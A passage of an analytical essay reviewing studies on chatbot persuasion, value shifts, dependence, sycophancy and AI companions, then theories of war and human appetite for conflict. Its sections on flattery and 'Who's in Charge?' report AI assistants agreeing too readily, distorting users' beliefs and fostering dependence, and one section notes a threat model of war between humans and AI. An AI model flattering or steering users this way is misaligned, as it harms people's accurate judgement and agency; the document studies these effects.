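| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
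| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People's moral judgements shifted in both directions after five minutes with a chatbot, and the shift lasted, but regression to the mean could explain some or all of it. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is where extreme ratings tend to go anyway. Suppose Ruth would rate the manager's act at 6 on most days, but gives it 8 because she is in a bad mood. Two weeks later she will probably give a rating closer to 6, whether or not anyone has argued with her.

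The neutral chats should show how much of this happens without persuasion, but their average doesn't, because high ratings that fall cancel out low ratings that rise. The study's main index of persuasion has the same weakness. It counts movement towards the middle after a persuasive chat as a success, whether the rating started high or low, but after a neutral chat it counts rises as positive and falls as negative.

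Teng and colleagues try to deal with this by separating the high and low ratings from the neutral chats. Neither group changed right after the chat, so the immediate effect of persuasion looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell even though nobody had argued for leniency. The persuaded ratings stayed about the same, which the researchers take as proof that persuasion lasted. But the paper reports no test of whether persuaded ratings ended up lower than unpersuaded ones that had started equally high, which is the comparison that matters. For example, if persuaded ratings fell from 7.5 to 6.8 over the whole period and unpersuaded ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, the chatbot's lasting effect would be only 0.2 points of the 0.7-point fall.

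The result for strictness is based on 26 people, because the others never gave a low enough rating to receive that treatment. The paper also claims that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the ratings right after the chat and two weeks later were not statistically significant.

The study also doesn't show that people were unaware of the influence. Teng and colleagues infer that they were unaware because they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can see that a salesman is trying to persuade them and still find him convincing. Asking people directly whether the chatbot had been trying to change their view, as Velez and colleagues did, would have been better.

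People's views on punishment changed less. Straight after the chat, the chatbot had a modest overall effect on how severely they wanted to punish the person, but this had disappeared two weeks later. At that point, those it had urged to be stricter did show a rise in how severely they wanted to punish. The researchers suggest that punishment moved little because the chatbot's instructions concerned only how immoral the act was. People may also have changed their rating on a scale more than their readiness to do anything about the act.

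Even if the shift lasted, people's values may not have changed. The chatbot was instructed to raise points such as the pressure someone was under and whether the consequences could be reversed. A person who hears these points may judge the manager less harshly because she now imagines the situation differently, even though she cares about fairness as much as before. A better test would be to ask her about new cases that the chatbot had never mentioned.

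### Value priorities

Rahman and colleagues measured broader values, using chatbots instructed to help people think and never to recommend a choice. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner prefers to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a fourth group read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

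After each dilemma, everyone filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. The researchers scored how much people valued personal concerns, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. They measured each answer against the person's own average, so that people who rated everything highly wouldn't distort the result.

All three groups that talked to a chatbot moved towards personal concerns, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than the group that only read. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost vanished. Some of the original effect may have come from having longer to think, since the conversations took several minutes longer than the reading.

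The short duration fits what psychologists know about values. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's general ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular decision. A conversation can make someone think about ambition without making her more ambitious. More lasting shifts are possible, however. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, done without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had an effect four weeks later.

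A brief shift in priorities can also have permanent results. If Ruth signs away the strip during the half-hour when peace seems more important than fairness, she will have lost it even if her old priorities return later that day. Assistants are particularly likely to have this kind of influence because people often consult them just before making a decision.

Surprisingly, people gave more weight to their own success and standing, while their concern for others hardly fell. If such conversations did have a lasting effect, this shift would make Ruth more likely to want her apple trees, the opposite of option (c). But the three models, each from a different company, all moved people in much the same direction, though nobody had asked them to. Different models would have to do that for AI to change humanity's values as a whole. People's ratings of the chatbots didn't predict whose values had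 shifted, so satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to detect the change.

### A preference for talking to AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether people would rather share their feelings with an AI or with another person. Participants stated their choice, then talked about a recent emotional experience for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a human stranger. The analysis covers 944 people. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

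Random assignment makes it likely that the conversations caused this gap, but the conversations with AI may not account for most of it. By the paper's counts, about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, so the share rose by only two or three points. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly in between, but it suggests that five minutes with a person changed people's preferences more than five minutes with an AI did.

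A longer trial that the researchers ran with OpenAI gives stronger evidence of a shift towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick more than one answer.

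| Daily conversations | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People who had impersonal conversations showed no change, which suggests that what people talked about mattered more than getting used to the software. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not compare them with people who didn't. The researchers recorded what people said they would do but did not check whom they turned to in practice. They took the last measurement as the month of daily use ended, so the preference may have faded soon afterwards. Most people still wanted to be able to talk to a human.

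This shift may be reasonable too. In the shorter experiments, many people found AI more supportive than they had expected. They may have wanted to feel understood all along, and changed their preference only because they learned that AI could make them feel that way. It would be more worrying if they had stopped caring whether another person understood them, but none of the questions could show whether they had.

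### Whether small changes add up

Researchers rechecked people's political opinions at most ten months after a single conversation, and their moral judgements at most two weeks after. The trials that exposed people to an AI system repeatedly lasted one or two months, but many people have now used these systems for years. None of the chatbot experiments tested children, whose values may be easier to shape.

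Whether years of use would do more than weeks depends largely on how quickly each change fades. Take the effect that Velez and colleagues found, 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, and suppose it happened again in every eight-week period. If nothing faded, the total after five years would be about 1.1 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of a group to beyond 86% of it. But if half of whatever had built up faded in each period, the total could never exceed

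0.034 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.068

however long the influence went on. The weekly surveys in that experiment showed no clear sign of growth, though the effects were too small for this to settle much. Opinions about a policy may also behave differently from habits or friendships, which can keep a change going after the original influence has stopped.

A decisive study would randomly give people different assistants, or none, for several years. It would measure their values before they started, every few months during use, and at least a year after they stopped. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to detect an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations, though using each person's earlier answers would reduce that number. Researchers would also have to compare people whose first answers were equally extreme, to avoid mistaking regression to the mean for persuasion.

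Besides questionnaires, the study would need to include real choices that require people to give something up, such as whether to spend an afternoon challenging an unfair bill. To check whether final wants had changed, researchers could also give people new facts and see whether their old preferences came back, as Owen's did under option (b).

Two obstacles would remain even with enough money. Researchers couldn't ethically spend years trying to weaken people's deepest values, so they would probably have to compare assistants that already differ. People also influence one another. If Ruth's assistant made her calmer, Owen might grow calmer too, even without an assistant, because she had stopped shouting back. Comparing the two of them would then miss part of the effect. Assigning whole towns or schools to one assistant would reduce this problem, but towns where people weren't already using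 one would become harder to find.

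## Comfort, engagement and the loss of agency

Ruth may stop doing much about her values even if they never change. She could still believe that people should keep what is theirs while her assistant answers Owen's letters, advises her which quarrels are worth having and keeps her evenings pleasant. She would then be losing agency, the capacity to form one's own judgements and aims, act on them and revise them.

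All three parts of agency can weaken while a person becomes more satisfied. Ruth forms fewer judgements of her own if she asks the assistant what to make of her sister's new husband before she has met him, and she may be glad to have the question settled. She acts on fewer of her aims if complaining to the assistant about a blocked footpath relieves the annoyance that would once have made her contact the council. She also has less reason to revise her aims if the assistant always agrees with her, because people tend to find out they are wrong when somebody objects or a plan fails, and both are unpleasant. Training for satisfaction can reward a system for changing people, but agency can weaken without that incentive, just because Ruth keeps asking for help and getting it.

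### Delegation and dependence

Delegating a task doesn't necessarily reduce a person's agency. If Owen pays an accountant to do his taxes, he can still spend a weekend doing them himself next year. Dependence is reliance that erodes the ability to take the task back. After fifteen years, Owen may no longer understand his finances well enough to spot a mistake or choose a better accountant.

Some dependence does little harm. Few patients could do their surgeon's job, but the surgeon doesn't decide how they spend the rest of their lives. Depending on someone for judgement is riskier, because people need judgement to notice that they have handed over too much. If Ruth gets out of practice at deciding what matters to her, she will also be worse at deciding whether to keep using the assistant.

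### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?*, a study published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for problems of this kind in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025.

In the study's terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really see it that way. Or she might let it write her comment to the planners because she is short of time, and the comment might misstate her view.

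This differs from losing agency, because the definition concerns what happens to someone in a particular situation, not what she is capable of. The woman who submits the misleading comment could have written a better one herself. The study also includes a separate rating of how far people relied on Claude to get through the day, which is closer to a measure of dependence.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, an occasional "should I send this now?" is mild, a habit of asking what to do about significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. Anthropic's own summary of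 the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but people use chatbots so much that there could still be many of them. If a service had a hundred million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

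In one group of conversations, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. In others, Claude told people that a partner was "toxic" or that they must leave. Some people consulted it before almost everything they did, with questions like "should I shower or eat first". About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed reliance this severe.

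These people had mostly asked for what Claude gave them. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along. So most of these cases, unlike option (c), don't involve an assistant bypassing someone's judgement. But "voluntarily" overstates how freely some of them chose. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the potential for disempowerment was higher when people were more vulnerable.

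Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential earned more approval than average on all three measures. Approval fell below average where the transcript showed that someone had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then telling it "it wasn't me". The researchers didn't follow anyone up, so this doesn't show that people changed their minds later. The rating and the regret came from the same conversation, and regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases, so low ratings are partly built into the result.

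The ratings for beliefs are more worrying. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, in some cases by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators, still approved of their conversations more than average. This is some evidence for premise 4 of the argument, that people who have changed will not object, though it concerns changes in beliefs rather than values.

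The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from around June, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't explain the whole increase. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models improved, people may also have complained less about simple failures, which would make other conversations a larger share of the total.

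The study's main limitation is that it mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, not actual harm. Seeing a doctor has this potential too, because the patient relies on her for both information and treatment. Someone who asks Claude for a script may never use it, or may use it with disastrous results and never mention it again. The researchers found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and had acted against their values in about 1 in 5,600. They found no such signs for value judgements, but they only looked within single conversations and expect the true rates to be higher. The ratings are also rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. So the study can't show how many people are losing agency, or whether the number is growing.

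### Flattery

Claude's most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree with people too readily. Experiments can show the effects of such agreement because researchers can randomly assign who gets it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 online forum posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, and the forum's community had decided that they had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

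The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering assistant or one more willing to disagree. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a quarrel. Believing the advice came from a human rather than an AI made no detectable difference. Participants trusted the flattering assistant more and were keener to use it again.

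Flattery mainly weakens people's ability to revise their judgements. It also complicates the fear that AI will make people too peaceable. If Ruth and Owen each have an assistant that takes their side about the hedge, both will be more comfortable, but the feud will probably get worse. Each assistant is rated by one neighbour at a time, and reconciling the two would not obviously improve its ratings.

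In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to three weeks of conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. By the end, people with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, but they spent no less time with other people.

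These differences are small, and because they are between two kinds of AI, they show the effect of flattery rather than of using AI in general. One of the team's shorter experiments suggests how they might arise. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, people expected it to take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them, and they felt less need to discuss the matter further. If Ruth reacted the same way, she might see her sister as often as before but stop asking her opinion about Owen, even though her sister is the person most likely to notice if Ruth is changing.

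People may choose flattery even when they have alternatives. In another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without being told which was which, and 54.6% picked the flattering one to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### Companions

AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people come to want a companion more than they enjoy it. This can happen with gambling and some drugs, and it would be a sign of dependence.

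In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, people became sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The warm versions also left people more interested in having an AI companion in future, but did not improve their emotional or social health.

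Twenty-three percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11. Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency, but it is much milder than an addiction. Some people who used the cold versions showed it too, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

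A month may be too short to show whether AI companions displace other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person.

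This result is weaker evidence than Kirk's trial because nobody assigned people to use the service. The study also measured later use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so it is unclear which came first. Someone might use a chatbot more because their friends have moved away. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, so at least some people can give it up.

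### When culture no longer depends on people

A society could lose agency even if most of its members used AI sensibly. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once machines do most of the work, institutions will serve people less, and voting and consumer choice will have less influence. For instance, a government that gets its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.

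The argument about culture is the most relevant here because culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to living things that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, which limited how harmful they could be, since a sect that ruins its members eventually dies out.

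AI could remove this limit. It can already write songs and stories, recommend them to people and discuss them as a friend would. Its output also becomes training material for later models, so a harmful idea might keep spreading no matter what happened to the people who believed it. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that descriptions of it entered the training data of other models, and a few lines of instructions could later make some of them behave the same way.

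People could adopt this culture without being forced to. Few people can offer unlimited patience and affection, but AI can supply both cheaply. Avoiding AI would become harder once most entertainment and conversation involved it. Societies do learn to resist harmful technologies, as they partly have with spam and addictive feeds, but this takes years. AI could produce new temptations faster than people learn to handle the old ones.

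Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Ruth might watch a new series every evening, written to suit her and better than anything on television today, but neither she nor anyone else would have much say in how culture developed. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems make culture mainly for each other, and people can no longer understand it or benefit from it.

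One objection is that culture will still have to please people as long as they choose what to watch and whom to talk to. This is a good reason to doubt the extreme outcome, which requires AI systems to become an audience in their own right. It is a weaker objection to the milder outcome, because something can hold people's attention without doing them much good, as Kirk's trial suggests. But the argument for such a shift relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, and nobody has measured whether the shift is under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

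*Who's in Charge?* suggests that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those who let an assistant make most of their choices get more done, they may win the jobs and audiences. More of the world's important work would then reflect values that nobody involved really holds.

### Good lives without freedom

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei asks whether people could end up "puppeted" by an AI that watches everything they do and constantly tells them what to do and say. They would have a good life of a sort, "but one that lacks freedom or any pride of accomplishment". He offers this as one example of what could go wrong, not as a forecast. Ordinary business incentives and "nominally consensual transactions" could be enough to cause it, without any AI attacking people or any government oppressing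 them.

Amodei, whose company sells the kind of product he is describing, suggests making sure that AI models have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. This would prevent puppeting only if those interests include running one's own life. Otherwise, a kind and competent AI could puppet Ruth while serving her long-term interests.

A defender of these services can object that Ruth chose hers, likes it and can cancel it tomorrow. People have always taken advice from priests, spouses and newspaper columnists. If the assistant saves her an hour a day and she has fewer rows with her sister, critics who call this a loss may just be describing a life they wouldn't want for themselves. And stopping her from using it would also take a decision out of her hands. (Whether she would be free if its owner had power over her but never used it is a separate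 question.)

There is also evidence that AI companions can benefit people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In a six-week study, students who used a companion designed to promote wellness had higher well-being at the end than students who weren't given one. Another study found that texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, but the students had first met briefly in person, which may have helped. People with nobody to text may have the most to gain from a chatbot, since it may be their only option, but they may also be at greatest risk. According to research summarised in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), heavy and dependent use is most likely to increase loneliness in people who lack support from others.

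The objection is right that using a service a lot, or even losing a skill to it, doesn't show that someone is worse off. Suppose Owen uses a navigation app for every drive and can no longer find his way across town without it. He still decides where to go, and if the app fails, he can ask for directions and arrive late. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count it as disempowerment when people lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation, because they don't need the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on their values. Owen does lose something, since he may never get to know the streets around him. But he would lose much more agency if the app began suggesting where he should go and he got used to going there.

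Suppose Ruth lets her assistant draft every hard conversation, including those with her boss about working on Sundays, her sister about money and Owen about the hedge. Working out what to say in conversations like these is a large part of working out what one thinks. Ruth might sit down to write to Owen in a fury and discover halfway through that she wants an apology more than she wants the strip. If the assistant writes the letter, she may never find this out. Owen may have an assistant answer it, and the two of them could exchange courteous letters for years without learning what the other minds about.

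But drafting can also increase someone's agency. A man who freezes in arguments, or who has to write to his landlord in a second language, may say nothing without help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that well-designed companions could strengthen people's capacity to govern themselves and help them handle human relationships with more maturity and skill. If Ruth rehearses with the assistant and then talks to her boss herself, she may need the assistant less next time.

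Asking what a person could do before helps to tell a gain from a loss. A short-sighted woman can't manage without her glasses, but they haven't taken away any ability she had. If Ruth could once write to her sister unaided and now can't, she has lost an ability. That ability matters more than Owen's sense of direction because she needs it to form and revise her own judgements.

Her behaviour would be more informative than her satisfaction. She could write down her own view before asking for the assistant's, and see whether she ever sticks to hers when they differ. She could also stop using it for two weeks. Missing it would prove little, since people also miss their friends, but putting off every difficult conversation until she got it back would be a bad sign. If she spends the time it saves her in the garden or with her sister, the assistant is helping her do more of what she cares about.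 But if she spends most of that time on further conversations with the assistant that she enjoys less and less, she is probably becoming dependent.

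## What the appetite for conflict is, and whether removing it would bring peace

An assistant that keeps Ruth comfortable may stop her quarrelling with Owen without making her any less inclined to quarrel. If it broke down, she might be quarrelling with him again within hours. Options (c) and (d) would remove the inclination. How much peace that would bring, between neighbours or countries, depends on how much of their fighting comes from inclination.

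Fights also need an occasion, which is something to fight about, such as the strip. They need means too, which are things to fight with, including weapons, lawyers and organisations that can get thousands of people to act together. The appetite makes people willing to use those means when an occasion arises. A survey removes the occasion for Ruth and Owen's quarrel but doesn't change their appetite for conflict.

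Changing people's circumstances can have a large effect on whether they fight. Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia* describes a 1954 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put two groups of 11-year-old boys in separate camps in an Oklahoma park. Apart from a few insults and scowls, they lived in peace for five days. Then he made them compete for limited food, and they fought until the researchers had to step in. The boys presumably had much the same motives on the sixth day as on the fifth. Bostrom expects advanced AI to produce so much wealth that people will have far less reason to fight over resources. If he is right, AI could bring a good deal of peace without changing anyone's motives. But people also compete for things that wealth can't supply to everyone, such as being their country's most admired general.

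How much harm people do depends on the means available to them as well as their appetite for conflict. Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers lucky. He thinks that if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, a small number of people would have destroyed many cities, even if everyone else had been peaceful.

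### Four motives

At least four motives may make people willing to fight. Aggression is the urge to hurt or dominate someone. Group hostility is dislike of people because they belong to another family, party or nation. Love of contest is enjoyment of testing oneself against a rival. Readiness to confront wrongs is willingness to accept danger or unpleasantness to stop an injustice.

Someone can have one of these without the others. A chess champion may love contests and never raise her voice, and a clerk who reports his employer's fraud may hate doing it. Ruth probably has some of all four. She enjoys a good row, has never liked Owen's family, wants to win, and believes that people should keep to what is theirs. So a treatment that "ends her urge to quarrel" could do several things. Few people would object if it only removed her dislike of Owen's family. But if it also removed her willingness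 to stand up for herself, she probably wouldn't stop someone from taking the rest of her garden.

In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, the philosopher and psychologist William James (1910) made the classic case for keeping some of these motives. He described himself as a pacifist but thought other pacifists misunderstood their opponents. He argued that warning people about the horror of war doesn't put them off, because the horror is part of the thrill. He believed that modern people inherited their love of fighting and glory from warlike tribes that had wiped out gentler ones. But he thought war had also taught people courage, discipline and the habit of putting the community before themselves. He considered these "martial virtues" permanently valuable, and warned that a peaceful society without them would invite attack.

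James wanted to direct the same motives into different work. Every young person would spend some years in an "army enlisted against Nature", mining coal, fishing in December, building roads or washing dishes. They would face hardship and take pride in serving their country without killing anyone. As evidence that this could work, he pointed to priests and doctors, who develop a similar character without going to war. The Spectator's *The Military Spirit and Pragmatism*, a reply from the same year, called the proposal enticing but probably unattainable. The proposal also suits some motives better than others. Digging tunnels may satisfy a young man's wish to prove himself, but it could leave his hatred of a neighbouring country unchanged.

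The political scientist Francis Fukuyama traces much conflict to the desire for recognition. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he uses Plato's word *thymos* for the part of the mind that wants others to acknowledge one's worth. People get angry when others treat them as worth less than they believe they are. Fukuyama considers the desire for recognition the origin of tyranny and imperialism, but also the psychological basis of courage, public spirit and justice. In *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he separates the demand to be recognised as an equal, which leads people to insist on their rights, from the demand to be recognised as superior, which causes trouble in any society of equals.

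Ruth may be angry about the strip because she wants Owen to treat her as an equal, or because she wants the whole street to know that nobody beats her. A treatment that simply made her less angry would weaken both demands.

Fukuyama also raises the possibility that peace and comfort will leave the desire for recognition unsatisfied. People who have everything except a chance to prove themselves might go back to fighting for prestige, this time with modern weapons. If so, comfort would not reliably keep the peace unless people also lost their appetite for conflict.

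Fukuyama (2004) argues in *Transhumanism* that people can't safely remove their bad traits, because their good ones depend on them. He says that without aggression people couldn't defend themselves, and without jealousy they would never feel love. Bostrom (2004), in a reply also called *Transhumanism*, answers Fukuyama's separate argument that altering human nature would undermine equal rights, but not his claim that good traits depend on bad ones. He comes closer in the Big Think interview, where he says it would be surprising if the best of all the possibilities were for people to remain exactly as they are now. That is plausible, but it doesn't show which changes would be improvements.

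Fukuyama gives examples of linked traits but little evidence that they can't be separated. Self-defence doesn't obviously require aggression, since the clerk who hated confrontation reported the fraud anyway. Biological research would be needed to find out whether a drug or gene edit could reduce aggression without reducing that kind of courage.

### Why people who dislike war fight anyway

Countries with no appetite for conflict might still go to war. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts by asking why wars happen at all. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the result that the war would have produced.

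In his example, two countries have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can each pay $20 to fight a war in which each has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them. Any split that gives both countries more than $30 is better for both than war, and there are plenty of these, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, suppose that country A would win with probability p, and that war would cost the two countries c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

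p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>

When war harms both sides, there is always a range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting. If countries go to war anyway, something must have stopped them from finding that range or agreeing on a point within it.

One obstacle is private information. If both countries feel certain of winning, each values war at $100 − $20 = $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share information about their armies, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

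Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan could have ruined its plan for winning by explaining it. Most historians think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had, and the Tsar regarded a war in Asia as a costly distraction.

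The other main obstacle is that countries can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. In a simplified version of Fearon's argument, two countries must divide $100 every year for ten years. A war would cost each of them $100 in total, and the winner would take all the money from then on. This year country B has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = $400 to it. From next year, its chance will be only 10%, so war will be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −$10, and B will have to accept whatever country A offers. Even if A lets B have the whole $100 this year, B can expect little or nothing afterwards, so it does better to fight now.

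If A promised B $45 a year and kept the promise, B would get $450 and A $550, which is better for both than war. But nothing will make A keep the promise once it is stronger, so B attacks now, even if it hates war and A has no plans to attack. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of roughly this kind.

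These obstacles could also cause a war between people and machines. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with theirs. Each side would struggle to judge the other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If those capabilities were also growing quickly, humans would have the same reason as country B to fight early. Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, neither of which requires people to become calmer.

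### What appetite adds

Fearon shows that wars can happen without an appetite for conflict, but the appetite can still make a difference. His argument assumes that both sides lose something by fighting, and he grants that it fails for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose each country gets $25 worth of satisfaction from the fight. War is then worth $30 + $25 = $55 to each, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much. If the satisfaction were worth $15, both would still accept any split that gave each of them between $45 and $55. But with so little room for agreement, a small misjudgement about the other side could start a war.

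Pride can have a similar effect. Mounk and Fukuyama discuss experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Many people would refuse $10 from someone who is keeping $90. If both of Fearon's countries refused anything below $40 as an insult, they could still make a deal, but not if each thought its superiority entitled it to $60.

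An appetite for conflict could still cause war where two of Fearon's other assumptions fail. He assumes that leaders don't love risk for its own sake, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. He also assumes that whoever decides on war suffers the harm it causes. In practice, leaders may enjoy the benefits while the harm falls on soldiers and citizens, and Fearon thinks such cases are very important even though he sets them aside. Making those leaders less warlike could prevent wars that making their citizens less warlike would not.

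The Spanish-American War of 1898 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. According to Fearon, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid fighting Spain over it. According to James, newspapers had printed the word "war" in letters three inches high for three months, and the public's eagerness swept McKinley along. If both are right, McKinley considered a peaceful bargain and the public's appetite for war helped defeat it. But James was giving his impression of the public mood, and Spain might have refused to sell anyway.

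Fukuyama points out that liberal democracies have rarely tried to conquer each other in the last two hundred years, and he thinks this is because they recognise each other as legitimate. If he is right, political institutions can satisfy a dangerous desire without anyone having to remove it. But Fearon's theory suggests the reason may instead be that democracies find it harder to bluff, because they argue about their plans in public.

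Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient. Countries nearly always have secrets, yet they are usually at peace. In Gartzke's view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Appetite for conflict might still affect how often wars happen, as weighting a coin affects how often it lands on heads. On this evidence, removing that appetite would probably make war rarer but would not end it.

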